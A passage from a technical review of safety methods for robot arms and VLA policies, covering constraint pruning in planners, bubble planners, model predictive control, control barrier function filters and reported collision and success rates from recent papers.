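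Chen and colleagues measured the overhead of this replanning on a simulated task in which two arms insert a peg into a socket, with 20 trials in each situation.

| Situation | Success rate | Time to the first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 100% | 7.6 s |
| Object out of reach | 55% | 12.4 s |
| Obstacle in the swept volume | 70% | 27.4 s |

Two imitation policies without a planner failed completely in the last two situations. Chen and colleagues attribute most of their own system's failures to collisions caused by noisy or incomplete depth data, so the obstacle map was a bigger weakness than the search.

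The search gets much slower as the table fills up. Finding the first plan took an average of 35 seconds with one blocking object, 55 with two, and 146 with three (standard deviation 190). For every object it moves, the planner has to find a grasp, a collision-free posture and a collision-free path, and any of these can fail.

The test also rejects more obstacle positions than necessary. Of the 57 it rejected, 17 would have caused no collision. It can also miss collisions, because the swept volume covers only the demonstrations, and a policy can drift away from them.

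Pruning can also happen inside a VLA. Some VLAs, including RT-2, output an action as a string of tokens, each standing for a small range of motion in one direction. Before choosing a token, the software can set the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescale the rest. Suppose the model gives 60% to moving the cup towards the laptop, 30% to holding still and 10% to moving away. Masking the move towards the laptop leaves 75% for holding still and 25% for moving away.

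Masking is difficult because the model generates its tokens one at a time, and whether a sideways motion is safe may depend on a height that has not been generated yet. A mask also checks only the next small motion, so the arm may stop at the edge of the column over the laptop and stay there instead of going around. Kim and colleagues' survey of work up to April 2026 lists limited evidence for safety measures that act during action generation as one of the field's persistent gaps.

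### Samples and edges in a path planner

A motion planner searches over configurations, each a setting of all the joint angles. A widely used method, the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), grows a tree from the arm's current configuration. It picks a random configuration, finds the nearest configuration in the tree, and tries to add an edge, a short straight motion from the nearest configuration towards the random one. The planner drops a new configuration if $h$ is negative there, and drops an edge if $h$ is negative anywhere along it. Dropping an edge early saves a lot of computation because the planner never generates the paths that would have continued from it.

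However, the planner can test only some of the infinitely many configurations on an edge. For example, the column over the laptop is 40 cm wide, so a cup 25 cm to the left or right of the laptop's centre has $h = 0.56$. Both waypoints pass the test, but the straight line between them crosses the middle of the keyboard, where $h = -1$. Closer waypoints reduce the problem, but they require more checks, and the planner can still miss a path that clips a corner.

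A bound on the slope of $h$ closes the gap. If $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$h(q') \ge h(q) - L\,\lVert q' - q \rVert,$$

so a single evaluation at $q$ clears every configuration within a distance of $h(q)/L$. With a slope of at most 1, a value of 0.3 rad clears everything within 0.3 rad. An edge of length $d$ needs no intermediate checks if the values at its two ends add up to at least $Ld$, because the cleared stretches then meet.

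This method can work for any $h$ with a known maximum slope, but some functions waste more space than others. For a cup 30 cm from the laptop's centre, the function above gives $h = 1.25$, and its slope between the cup and the column is at most 0.15 per centimetre. One evaluation therefore clears $1.25 / 0.15 \approx 8.3$ cm, although the true gap is 10 cm. A function that measures distance directly has a slope of 1 nearly everywhere and would clear the full 10 cm.

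### Clearing a whole region with one evaluation

In *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control* (2026), Long, Lee and colleagues built a planner around this property. Their $h$ measures how far, in radians, the joints would have to turn before the arm touched an obstacle or itself. A neural network learned these distances from precomputed contacts between the arm and a grid of 64,000 points in the workspace. At run time a depth camera supplies the obstacle points, and $h$ is the smallest distance to any of them or to a self-collision.

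The network has learned the arm's geometry but nothing about cups or laptops. An engineer could fill the column over the laptop with artificial obstacle points, but this would keep the whole arm out of the column, whatever it was carrying.

Long and colleagues call the region that one evaluation clears a bubble. Its radius is $r(q) = h(q) - 0.05$ rad, where the subtracted amount is a safety margin. After placing a bubble around the starting configuration, the planner repeats these steps:

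1. Pick a random configuration, favouring the goal 10% of the time.
2. Find the nearest bubble and, if the random configuration lies outside it, step from that bubble towards the random configuration by a distance that depends on the bubble's radius.
3. Evaluate $h$ there and create a new bubble, unless its radius would be below a set minimum.
4. Connect the new bubble to every bubble that it overlaps.

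At $h = 0.3$ the bubble has a radius of 0.25 rad. The ordinary planners in the comparison checked their edges every 0.04 rad, so they needed about six checks to cover that distance in one direction.

Once the bubbles connect the start to a goal, a shortest-path search picks a chain of them and an optimiser fits a smooth curve through the chain. The curve consists of Bézier segments, each of which stays within the smallest convex region that contains its control points. Bubbles are convex, so keeping a segment's control points inside one bubble keeps the whole segment there, and the finished curve needs no further collision checks.

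The first three columns of figures below come from 50 simulated trials with a six-joint arm, and the last column comes from 20 trials on the physical arm.

| Planner | Collision checks | Search | Smoothing | Total on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRT with the same learned $h$ | 3,415 | 0.32 s | 0.47 s | 1.02 s |
| RRT-Connect (grows a tree from each end) | 3,437 | 0.04 s | 0.55 s | 1.05 s |
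| Lazy RRT (postpones edge checks) | 2,741 | 0.04 s | 0.48 s | 0.96 s |
| Bubbles | 279 | 0.11 s | 0.08 s | 0.22 s |

The bubble planner used about a tenth of the checks, but its search was slower than RRT-Connect's or Lazy RRT's. Its total time was still lower because the other planners have to smooth their paths separately. The total time fell by a factor of about three in simulation and four on the real arm, which is useful but much less than the reduction in checks.

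The guarantee is also weaker than the geometry implies. Exact distances have a slope of 1, but training only penalises departures from that slope, so the network's slope can be steeper in places. On test data the network's mean error was 0.041 rad and its root-mean-square error was 0.073 rad, which is larger than the 0.05 rad margin. If the network overestimates $h$ by 0.073 rad, the bubble extends 0.023 rad past the point of contact, or 1.6 cm for a hand 0.7 m from the turning joint.

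Long and colleagues acknowledge that bubbles can be too large, and they rely on a filter that corrects commands during execution. When a plain controller tracked the planned paths in simulation, the arm reached its goal safely in only 68% of trials with static obstacles and 18% with moving ones. Tracking errors may explain some of the failures with static obstacles. With the filter, both success rates rose to 100%.

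### Trajectories drawn from a learned policy

Many learned policies are generative, meaning they can produce a different motion each time they run. The planner can draw many motions from such a policy, discard those that violate $h$, and pick from the rest. This needs no retraining, so a user can add a constraint to an existing policy in seconds.

Removing unsafe candidates wastes samples. If a fraction $p$ of samples is permitted, the planner needs $n/p$ samples on average to get $n$ permitted ones. When 5% are permitted, it needs 200 samples on average to get ten, and about 310 to have a 95% chance of getting ten. At the same rate, a planner that has time for only 20 samples has a 36% chance of finding no permitted action.

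Checking many trajectories also takes time. If each of 200 trajectories has 50 waypoints, the planner has to evaluate $h$ at 10,000 configurations. Long and colleagues' network takes 7 ms to compare 100 configurations with 1,000 obstacle points, so at the same rate, checking all 10,000 would take 0.7 seconds.

These figures assume that the samples are independent. If all the demonstrators carried cups straight across an empty table, the policy will keep proposing that route even when it passes over the laptop, and drawing ten times as many samples may not produce a detour.

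A planner can save time by preparing its candidate actions in advance. *Exploiting Structure for Real-Time Robot Motion Planning and Control* (Olin, 2026) describes a robot that intercepts flying objects. The robot stores a sparse graph of short, executable motions and re-evaluates them as its estimate of the object's path changes, so it can replan within milliseconds. This works when a modest set of stored motions covers the task.

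Another way is to generate fewer unsafe candidates. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) discusses an earlier method, SafeDiffuser, which builds safety conditions into how a diffusion policy generates motion. The paper notes that SafeDiffuser relies on handwritten conditions and access to a simulator.

### The same quantity as a cost and as a test

In *Beyond the End-Effector*, Huang, Seita and Bıyık (2026) guide the search with a soft cost, then discard candidates that fail a hard test. They study tasks in which the robot's hand is already busy. In one, the arm must push a cabinet door shut with its forearm or wrist while the hand keeps a plate level. A vision-language model reads the task description and fills in constraint templates, which limit either the tilt of the hand or the region it may occupy. For the plate, the tilt $\gamma$ may be at most 25°, so $h = 25° - \gamma$.

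A policy learned from ten bare-handed human demonstrations proposes where the arm should press and in which direction. An optimiser then looks for arm postures that achieve this at each of four or eight waypoints. During this search, the constraint violation, $\max(0, -h)$, is a soft penalty, so reducing the tilt from 35° to 30° counts as progress. Without this penalty, most of the search would probably be wasted, because few random postures hold a plate level. The planner then discards any posture whose violation is above zero, because the soft penalty alone could allow a few degrees of tilt in exchange for better contact with the door.

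Huang and colleagues penalise the angle itself, although its cosine would be simpler to compute. The cosine barely changes at small angles, so a penalty based on it would correct small violations only weakly. At the edge of a 5° limit, the gradient of such a penalty would be less than a tenth of its maximum.

The planner assembles the surviving postures into a motion by beam search, which keeps the 20 best partial motions at each waypoint and extends each with up to 32 new contact points. It ranks complete motions by their feasibility margin, the smallest share of any limit that remains unused at any waypoint. For example, if tilt is the tightest limit and reaches 20° of the allowed 25°, the margin is 20%. The planner compares path length only between motions with the same margin and the same amount of sliding at the contact.

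On a real seven-joint arm, this system succeeded in 78% of 40 trials with the constraints and 75% without them. The baseline, KALM, used the same constraint handling but predicted a full position and orientation for one link of the arm. Its success rate fell from 58% to 33% when the constraints applied. The gap was larger when Huang and colleagues replayed 30 recorded scenes of a faucet task through both planners. KALM found a plan in 29 scenes without the constraint and in only 3 with it, while their own planner found one in all 30 either way. Pruning therefore does little harm when the planner can reach the same goal in many ways, but it severely limits the planner when the policy has already fixed the details.

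Generating the constraints took 28.3 of the 34.6 seconds in one run, so the speed of pruning was not the main limit either. In an audit of 100 generated sets of constraints, 94 were correct, six were too strict and none was too loose. The true rate of sets that are too loose could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Huang and colleagues also point out that these constraints protect only the hand's task and guarantee nothing about people near the robot.

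The planner tests tilt only at the waypoints. It checks for collisions between them, but the plate could still tilt too far there. A slope bound can limit this tilt, because turning a joint by one degree changes the hand's tilt by at most one degree. If the tilt is 20° at two neighbouring waypoints and the joints turn by no more than 10° in total between them, the tilt cannot exceed 25° along the way. For larger movements, the planner could add a test at the midpoint and apply the same rule to each half.

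### Constraints inside model predictive control

The methods so far all list candidates and cross some out. Model predictive control (MPC) excludes actions without listing them. At each step it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \quad h(x_k) \ge 0,$$

where $\ell$ is the task cost of one step and $f$ predicts the next state. The robot executes the first action or the first few, and then solves the problem again from its new state. Qiu and colleagues' planner imposes its learned keypoint thresholds as hard inequalities of this kind.

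A typical solver starts from a guess and replaces $h$ with a straight-line approximation around it. Suppose the guess puts the cup 10 cm from the laptop's centre, where $h = -0.75$ and the slope is 0.05 per centimetre. Under this approximation, the cup must move at least 15 cm outwards, to 25 cm. A new approximation at 25 cm allows the cup to come back to 20.5 cm, and a third brings it almost exactly to the edge at 20 cm. The solver thus finds the closest permitted position without testing and rejecting other positions.

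This efficiency depends on the shape of $h$. The slope is zero directly over the laptop's centre, so it gives the solver no direction to move in. A learned classifier that outputs nearly the same score throughout the forbidden region causes the same problem over a larger area. A grid of forbidden cells has no useful slope anywhere, but a sampling planner can still use it easily.

The solver also finds only a local solution. If the guess passes the laptop on the left and a wall blocks that side, the solver may report failure even though the right side is open. An engineer can start the solver from several guesses, but this brings back some of the extra computation that sampling requires.

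MPC looks ahead only as far as its horizon. At 0.5 m/s, a one-second horizon covers 50 cm, and the plan may end with the cup moving fast towards a hazard just beyond that distance. The usual solution is to add a condition on the plan's last state, for example that the arm is at rest in a permitted position. The robot can then always finish the current plan and stop, provided the prediction is right and nothing else in the scene moves.

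Some forms of MPC, such as model predictive path integral control (MPPI), do draw samples. MPPI generates many action sequences, scores each one and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better. When Long and colleagues used MPPI as a planner for the six-joint arm in simulation, it needed about 1.3 million collision checks and 5.0 seconds, and its paths were more than twice as long as the bubble planner's. The average needs its own collision check, because one sequence may pass the laptop on the left and another on the right while their average goes straight over it.

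### The selection problem

A learned test makes mistakes, and choosing the best of many candidates makes those mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a planner generates 10 safe candidates and 40 unsafe ones, and its test has a false-safe rate of 2%, meaning that it passes 2% of unsafe candidates. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one unsafe candidate survives is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} = 0.55.$$

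If the planner chose randomly among the candidates that pass the safety test, it would pick an unsafe one about 7% of the time. But it chooses the one with the best task score, and unsafe routes are often shorter because the constraint forbids a shortcut. If unsafe candidates that pass always outscore the safe ones, the planner picks an unsafe one 55% of the time, even though the test catches 98% of unsafe candidates.

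Drawing more samples raises the chance that an unsafe candidate passes the filter. The 200 samples needed for ten usable candidates include 190 unsafe ones, and the probability that at least one of those passes is 98%.

In practice, the test's errors are rarely independent. If all 40 unsafe candidates pass through the same misjudged gap, the test may accept all of them or none. The probability that any unsafe candidate is accepted could then be as low as 2%, which is better than with independent errors. But when the test does fail, it accepts all 40, and the planner will probably make the same mistake whenever it encounters that scene.

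MPC has the same problem, even though it doesn't choose from a list of candidates. When the constraint prevents a shorter route, the solver places the path exactly where the learned $h$ equals zero. Any overestimate of $h$ there puts the path on the unsafe side of the true limit.

A margin is the simplest remedy, but it may have to be large. If a candidate just touches an obstacle, its true $h$ is zero. With a margin of 0.05 rad, this candidate passes 25% of the time if the errors follow a normal distribution with Long and colleagues' root-mean-square value of 0.073 rad. Reducing this to 2% takes a margin of 0.15 rad, or about 10 cm at a hand 0.7 m from the joint. The margin has to be 0.25 rad, or about 18 cm, to keep the probability that any of 40 such candidates passes at 1%. A robot on a crowded table may have no path with that much clearance. The normal distribution also probably underestimates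 how often unsafe candidates pass at large margins, because the network's mean error is low for its root-mean-square error, which suggests that a few of its errors are very large.

A second check helps much more if its errors are independent of the first's. If two independent tests each pass 2% of unsafe candidates, only 0.04% pass both, and the probability that any of the 40 survives drops from 55% to 1.6%. If the second test catches only half of what the first one misses, the probability is still 33%. Two networks that learned from the same demonstrations are likely to miss the same unsafe actions, so the second check should use other information, such as a geometric model of the scene or a physics simulation. It can be slow, since the planner needs to run it only on the top-ranked candidate and move down the list if that one fails.

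Huang and colleagues rank candidates by safety margin, which stops the planner from favouring a candidate because it is short. This should help when the test's errors are small, because a candidate that barely passes by mistake will rank low. It does not help when the learned $h$ is far too high somewhere, because a candidate that goes there appears to have the largest margin and the planner chooses it.

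Large errors are most likely in situations unlike the training data, so the planner can also prune candidates that lead to unfamiliar states. Ahmed and colleagues built an $h$ for this purpose. They vary the poses from the demonstrations, generate the camera image from each new pose, and keep a pose only if the goal is visible and the policy's vision network responds much as it did to the demonstrations. This $h$ does not test for hazards, so it could accept a familiar scene with the laptop in full view. It would be most useful alongside a hazard test, where it could remove the candidates that the hazard test judges least reliably.

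## Correcting unsafe commands during execution

A planner prunes candidate actions before the arm moves, but its prediction can fail once motion begins, for example when someone reaches across the table. A safety filter between the policy or planner and the motors corrects individual commands as they arrive. It has to act while the robot can still avoid a violation, which may be well before $h$ reaches zero.

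### The point of no return

Suppose a mobile robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs $v^2/(2a) = 0.25$ m to stop. If the safety constraint only requires the distance to the wall, $h$, to be positive, a robot at $h = 0.20$ m satisfies it but cannot stop before hitting the wall.

Reachability analysis finds all such states. It starts with the set of failure states, adds every state from which all available actions lead into the set, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. For example, a robot moving along a row of cells toward a wall can travel up to 3 cells per step and change its speed by one before each move. At distance 1 and speed 2, it hits the wall even if it slows down, so the first pass adds this state. At distance 3 and speed 3, slowing down takes it to distance 1 at speed 2, which is already in the set, so the second pass adds this state too.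 At distance 4 and speed 3, the robot can still stop in time, and the third pass adds nothing.

A value function $V$ stores the same result with a measure of how close the robot will come to failing:

$$V(x) = \min\Bigl(h(x),\ \max_u V\bigl(f(x,u)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $f$ predicts the next state. $V(x)$ is the lowest value that $h$ will take if the robot acts as well as possible from $x$ onwards. For the robot 0.20 m from the wall, $V = 0.20 - 0.25 = -0.05$, so even full braking comes 5 cm short. To allow for pushes or slipping, an engineer can make the calculation assume the worst disturbance within a stated bound.

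The exact calculation needs a table of states, which becomes too large for an arm, as Chou and colleagues' grid of cells did. Researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate $V$, which also lets them start from labelled failures when they can't write down $h$. Suppose a classifier gives a score of −1 to the video frame in which a cup spills and +0.6 to the frame before it. If no action in the earlier frame would have prevented the spill, the best value reachable from that frame is −1, so training changes the frame's target to −1. Repeated training carries the −1 back, frame by frame, until it reaches a frame where some action keeps the water in the cup.

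*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) studies filters of this kind, called latent safety filters. One network compresses camera images into a code that serves as the state, and another learned model predicts how the code changes. This extends reachability to constraints such as not spilling, but the resulting $V$ is an estimate and lacks the guarantee of the exact calculation.

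### Limiting how fast the robot may approach

A control barrier function (CBF) restricts the robot's approach well before the boundary, through the condition

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and the gain $\alpha$ is a positive number. Multiplying $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiating gives the reason this works:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(e^{\alpha t} h\bigr) = e^{\alpha t}\bigl(\dot h + \alpha h\bigr) \ge 0.$$

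The product $h(t)\,e^{\alpha t}$ never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. A robot that starts on the safe side may approach the boundary but never crosses it.

Suppose $h$ is the distance to the boundary and the gain $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The robot may then approach at a speed of at most $2h$, which is 0.6 m/s at 0.3 m, 0.2 m/s at 0.1 m, and zero at the boundary. A robot that starts 0.3 m away and always approaches at the maximum allowed speed is still 4 cm away after one second. Engineers can make the robot more cautious by lowering the gain, which makes it slow down earlier. If the robot is 5 cm past the boundary, the condition requires it to back out at 0.1 m/s or faster.

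To turn the condition into a filter, write the robot's motion as $\dot x = F(x) + G(x)u$. This form covers most robots, including an arm that accepts joint velocities. By the chain rule, $\dot h = \nabla h \cdot (F + Gu)$, which is linear in the command $u$. The nearest permitted command to the proposed one, $u_{\text{prop}}$, is therefore the solution of a quadratic program (QP):

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \bigl(F(x) + G(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

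If the proposed command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, with one constraint and a directly commanded velocity, the answer is

$$u = u_{\text{prop}} + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot u_{\text{prop}}}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\, \nabla h.$$

Suppose the hand is 0.3 m from a flat boundary and the policy commands 1 m/s towards it and 0.5 m/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the boundary to 0.6 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. An obstacle to one side therefore deflects the arm, but one straight ahead can stop it, because the QP only computes the safe command nearest to the policy's and doesn't plan a way around.

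To protect several parts of the arm, an engineer adds one linear constraint for each part. The arm's Jacobian, a matrix that converts joint velocities into the velocity of a chosen point on the arm, expresses all of these constraints in terms of the same seven joint velocities. The QP stays small enough to solve in milliseconds.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires an $h$ for which the robot can always satisfy the condition, and plain distance does not always qualify. With a gain of 5, the condition permits 1 m/s at 0.20 m from the wall, where the robot from the first example can no longer stop in time. Lowering the gain to 2 fixes this, because a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s then needs to brake at no more than 2 m/s², which is exactly what the motors can deliver. Another remedy is to include the braking distance in $h$, as $V$ does. The slope $\nabla h$ must also be non-zero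 at the boundary, or the command has no influence on $h$ there.

The model has to include everything that changes $h$. If a person's hand moves towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, $h$ falls at that rate even when the arm is still. With a gain of 2, the arm may approach at only 0.1 m/s when the gap is 0.3 m, and it has to retreat when the gap is below 0.25 m. A filter that treats the hand as stationary would permit 0.6 m/s at the same 0.3 m gap.

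Finally, the arm has to execute the corrected command. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) state the usual condition for arms, which is that a guarantee about joint velocities carries over to the full mechanics only if the low-level controller tracks those velocities well enough. A safety margin can cover a bounded tracking error. If $h$ can fall faster than commanded by up to $e$, it may drop as low as $-e/\alpha$, so an error of 5 cm/s with a gain $\alpha$ of 2 per second calls for a margin of 2.5 cm. The proof also assumes continuous control, while real commands stay fixed between cycles, and it does not cover an $h$ that puts the boundary in the wrong place.

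### Backup policies and predictive filters

A filter can also use $V$ as a switch. It passes every command that keeps the robot in the safe set and hands control to a backup policy, such as full braking, when a command would take the robot out of the set. Hsu and colleagues call this filter least-restrictive when it uses the largest possible safe set, because it then overrides only commands that would immediately take the robot out of that set. They note that some safe set is easy to find, since a robot that never moves in a static room stays safe, but it is hard to find one large enough for the robot to work in.

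A predictive safety filter needs no precomputed $V$. In each cycle it looks for a short sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the proposed command and ends in a state known to be safe:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k),\quad h(x_k) \ge 0,\quad x_N \in S,$$

where $S$ might contain all collision-free states at rest. The robot executes $u_0$ and stores the rest. If the solver finds nothing in the next cycle, the robot follows the stored sequence to a stop. The equations resemble model predictive control, but the filter has no task cost and only checks that a safe continuation exists.

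The three filters respond differently when the robot drives at the wall at 1 m/s with a 0.1-second cycle.

| Filter | Starts to act | Correction | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Below 0.35 m | Full braking at 2 m/s² | Safe set and backup policy |
| Predictive | Below 0.35 m | Just enough braking to keep a stop possible (about 1 m/s² at 0.30 m), then harder | Model, and time to optimise a sequence |
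| CBF, gain 2 | Below 0.50 m | Braking at about 2 m/s² at first, then ever more gently | Valid $h$ |

A predictive filter lets the robot use more of the space in front of the wall, but it solves a larger optimization problem in each cycle, and for an arm among obstacles that problem may have several local solutions. The CBF filter takes little compute because it doesn't look ahead, so $h$ alone has to capture whether the robot can stay safe from its current state.

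Switching can also disrupt the task, because the backup policy replaces the whole command, including the sideways motion that was safe. An arm carrying a full cup may spill it by braking hard. If the backup policy then pulls the arm back, the original policy may steer it back to the same spot and trigger another switch. Nakamura and colleagues argue that such discrete switching can undermine the task performance that makes policies driven by camera images worth using. They also show that existing training methods produce a $V$ that doesn't work in a CBF condition, which would be the natural alternative to switching.

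One cause is that the classifier is trained only to get the sign right, which pushes its score to nearly +1 everywhere on the safe side and nearly −1 on the other. Suppose the score drops from +1 to −1 over 1 cm. Before the drop, the slope is zero and the condition restricts nothing. At the top of the drop, the slope is 200 per metre, so with a gain of 2 the permitted speed is 1 cm/s. If the same drop took 40 cm, the permitted speed at the top would be 40 cm/s. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the bound on the steepness of $V$ grows in proportion to the classifier's steepness. They therefore penalize steep gradients when training the classifier, which requires no extra labels.

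The other cause is the training data. Most methods learn $V$ from the backup policy's own behaviour, which includes few examples of the commands the filter has to judge, namely those the task policy issues near a hazard. Nakamura and colleagues mix data from both policies. They report twice the success rate of earlier switching methods, in simulation and on a real robot with a vision-based policy. This is their own comparison, but both changes address causes they had identified beforehand, so the result is more convincing than a gain from tuning alone.

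### Filters that guard a VLA's hand

Several groups have placed CBF filters behind VLAs. Four recent systems use the same policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, and the same simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO, so they can be compared fairly closely. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced both the benchmark and the earliest of the four filters, AEGIS. The benchmark adds an obstacle to 16 manipulation tasks, either near the target object or in the arm's path, and has 1,600 episodes.

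At the start of an episode, AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the most critical obstacle. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS removes outliers, fits the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points, and uses another ellipsoid for the robot's hand. The value $h$ is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the hand's ellipsoid. The plane turns as the hand moves so that $h$ stays close to the true gap. The QP has one constraint and takes 0.36 ms.

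The filter reduced collisions from 82.9% to 31.1% of episodes and raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success improved because the unfiltered policy often knocked the obstacle over, which could then hide the target. On the longest tasks, though, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusual heights, where the policy behaves erratically.

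Their theorem guarantees that the hand will not hit the obstacle, provided the model identifies the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The second condition may not hold, because the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre before fitting its ellipsoid. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to misidentified obstacles, poor localisation and this kind of trimming. Others involve the forearm and elbow, which are unguarded.

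AEGIS fixes its obstacle at the start, so it cannot follow one that moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow vision-language model by reading the target from the VLA. In one attention head (a component that weights different parts of the input), the weights concentrate on the object that the policy is about to approach. The filter treats everything except that object as an obstacle. If no object clearly has the most weight, the filter treats them all as obstacles. A tracker updates the obstacles' positions at every control step.

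When obstacles moved during the episode, the attention-guided filter had an average collision rate of 26.9%, against 76.3% without a filter and 70.8% for a baseline that received exact obstacle positions at the start but never updated them. On static scenes, the filter had a higher collision rate than this baseline, at 27.4% against 20.8%. The complete filter takes 49.3 ms of each 50 ms control cycle, mostly for vision. Park and colleagues describe their $h$ as a practical safety margin and do not claim a formal certificate. Like AEGIS, the filter guards only the hand.

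### Guarding more of the arm

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) extend AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, but not the elbow or upper arm. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the same QP, which takes at most 2.2 ms in 99% of steps on a laptop processor. The software tracks a few image points on the hazard and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid to match, instead of detecting the hazard again.

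Over six conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. The rate of safe success, or finishing the task without a collision, rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. AEGIS, which Agarwal and Raghunathan ran from its public code, had a collision rate of 35.7% and a safe success rate of 44.9%, though the difference in safe success was not statistically significant. In a separate test on static scenes, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the hand, with nothing else changed, reduced the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%.

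Perception error explains less of the filter's remaining collision rate than Hu and colleagues' account would suggest. In one condition, the collision rate was 22.4% with the filter's camera-based estimate of the hazard and 18.4% when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and motion. Some of the remaining collisions come from the definition, which counts any disturbance of the hazard by more than 1 mm as a collision, even if the arm never touched it. When only recorded contacts are counted, the rate over all six conditions was 13.2% with the filter and 53.9% without it. Agarwal and Raghunathan also list departures from the theory: the QP only approximates how the forearm moves, it omits the hazard's velocity, and the robot executes the unfiltered command when the QP has no solution.

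A small physical robot arm touched a hand-carried hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance if the episodes were independent. The arm completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their filter doesn't need to name an obstacle. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones from depth data, and computes $h$ for the free space by solving Poisson's equation,

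$$\nabla^2 h = f \ \text{ with } f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \text{ on every surface}.$$

The solution is positive in free space and smooth, so it has the gradient a CBF needs. For a one-dimensional gap 0.6 m wide with $f = -2$, the solution is $h = x(0.6 - x)$, which is 0.05 at 10 cm from either side and peaks at 0.09 in the middle.

The filter applies the CBF condition at 679 points on the surfaces of the arm and the held object, and enlarges the obstacles slightly to account for the gaps between points. It treats the VLA's action chunk as a path to follow, with a slack variable that lets the arm leave the path when safety requires it. A grid of 1 cm cells covers the task area and a 3 cm grid covers the rest. With this layout the computation takes 8.5 ms, compared with 262 ms for 1 cm cells everywhere.

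The collision rate fell from 76.9% to 8.8%. It was 23.3% when the filter omitted the points on the held object and so protected the arm but not the cup. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a Franka FR3 while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. In the trial they present, $h$ stayed positive throughout and the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks, but this is a demonstration and gives no success rate.

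| Filter | Protects | Obstacles | Collisions without → with | Task success without → with | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Hand | Static | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 0.36 ms (QP only) |
| Park and colleagues | Hand | Static | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% | 49.3 ms (with vision) |
| Park and colleagues | Hand | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 49.3 ms (with vision) |
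| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Hand, wrist, forearm | Static | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% | 2.2 ms (QP only) |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Hand, wrist, forearm | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 2.2 ms (QP only) |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm, held object | Static | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 8.5 ms (Poisson solve and QP) |

The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their four groups of tasks. The papers define collisions differently, so small differences between rows mean little. However, two other groups measured collision rates for AEGIS close to the original 31.1%, although each changed some details. Agarwal and Raghunathan measured 30.8% on static scenes, and Wilkinson and colleagues measured 27.0%.

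Fewer collisions have not led to a matching increase in task success. Wilkinson and colleagues measured safe success at 52.1% for their own filter and 54.4% for AEGIS, even though AEGIS collided three times as often. In one group of tasks, their filter lowered ordinary success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some of those failures occurred because the VLA kept reaching for an object that the filter would not let it touch, and others because the task required a longer detour than the VLA could plan.

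All four filters enforce geometric constraints, and learning is used at most to choose which objects to avoid. None would keep a cup of water out of the empty space above a laptop. The Poisson filter probably could with a modest change, because each point has its own constraint. An engineer could mark the column above the laptop as occupied in a second map and apply that map only to the points on the cup.

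### Building the limit into action generation

A filter changes commands after the policy has produced them, so the policy never learns to work within the limit. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin et al., 2026) places the constraint inside the policy instead. The method applies to flow-matching policies such as $\pi_{0.5}$, which start from a random action chunk and improve it in a fixed number of small updates. If an update would cross a limit, ActSafeGuard shortens it to end at the limit, so a chunk that starts within the limits stays within them. For example, if a joint angle in the chunk is 0.8 rad, the limit is 1.0 rad and the update would add 0.4 rad, the method halves the update.

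The same operation runs during training, so the policy learns to aim along a limit instead of into it. How much this helps depends on the task. When Ma and colleagues blocked the training signal from passing through the shortening step, success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%, although every action still met the limits. On another task, success fell only from 97% to 95%.

The limits in these tests apply to joint angles and speeds, not obstacles. Ma and colleagues took them mainly from the largest and smallest values in the demonstrations, which is a very simple but fragile way to learn a constraint. For the shoe task, one joint's learned speed limit is 3.98 rad (228°) per control step, while no other joint's exceeds 0.33 rad. The larger limit is probably a recording artefact, and it leaves that joint's speed effectively unlimited.

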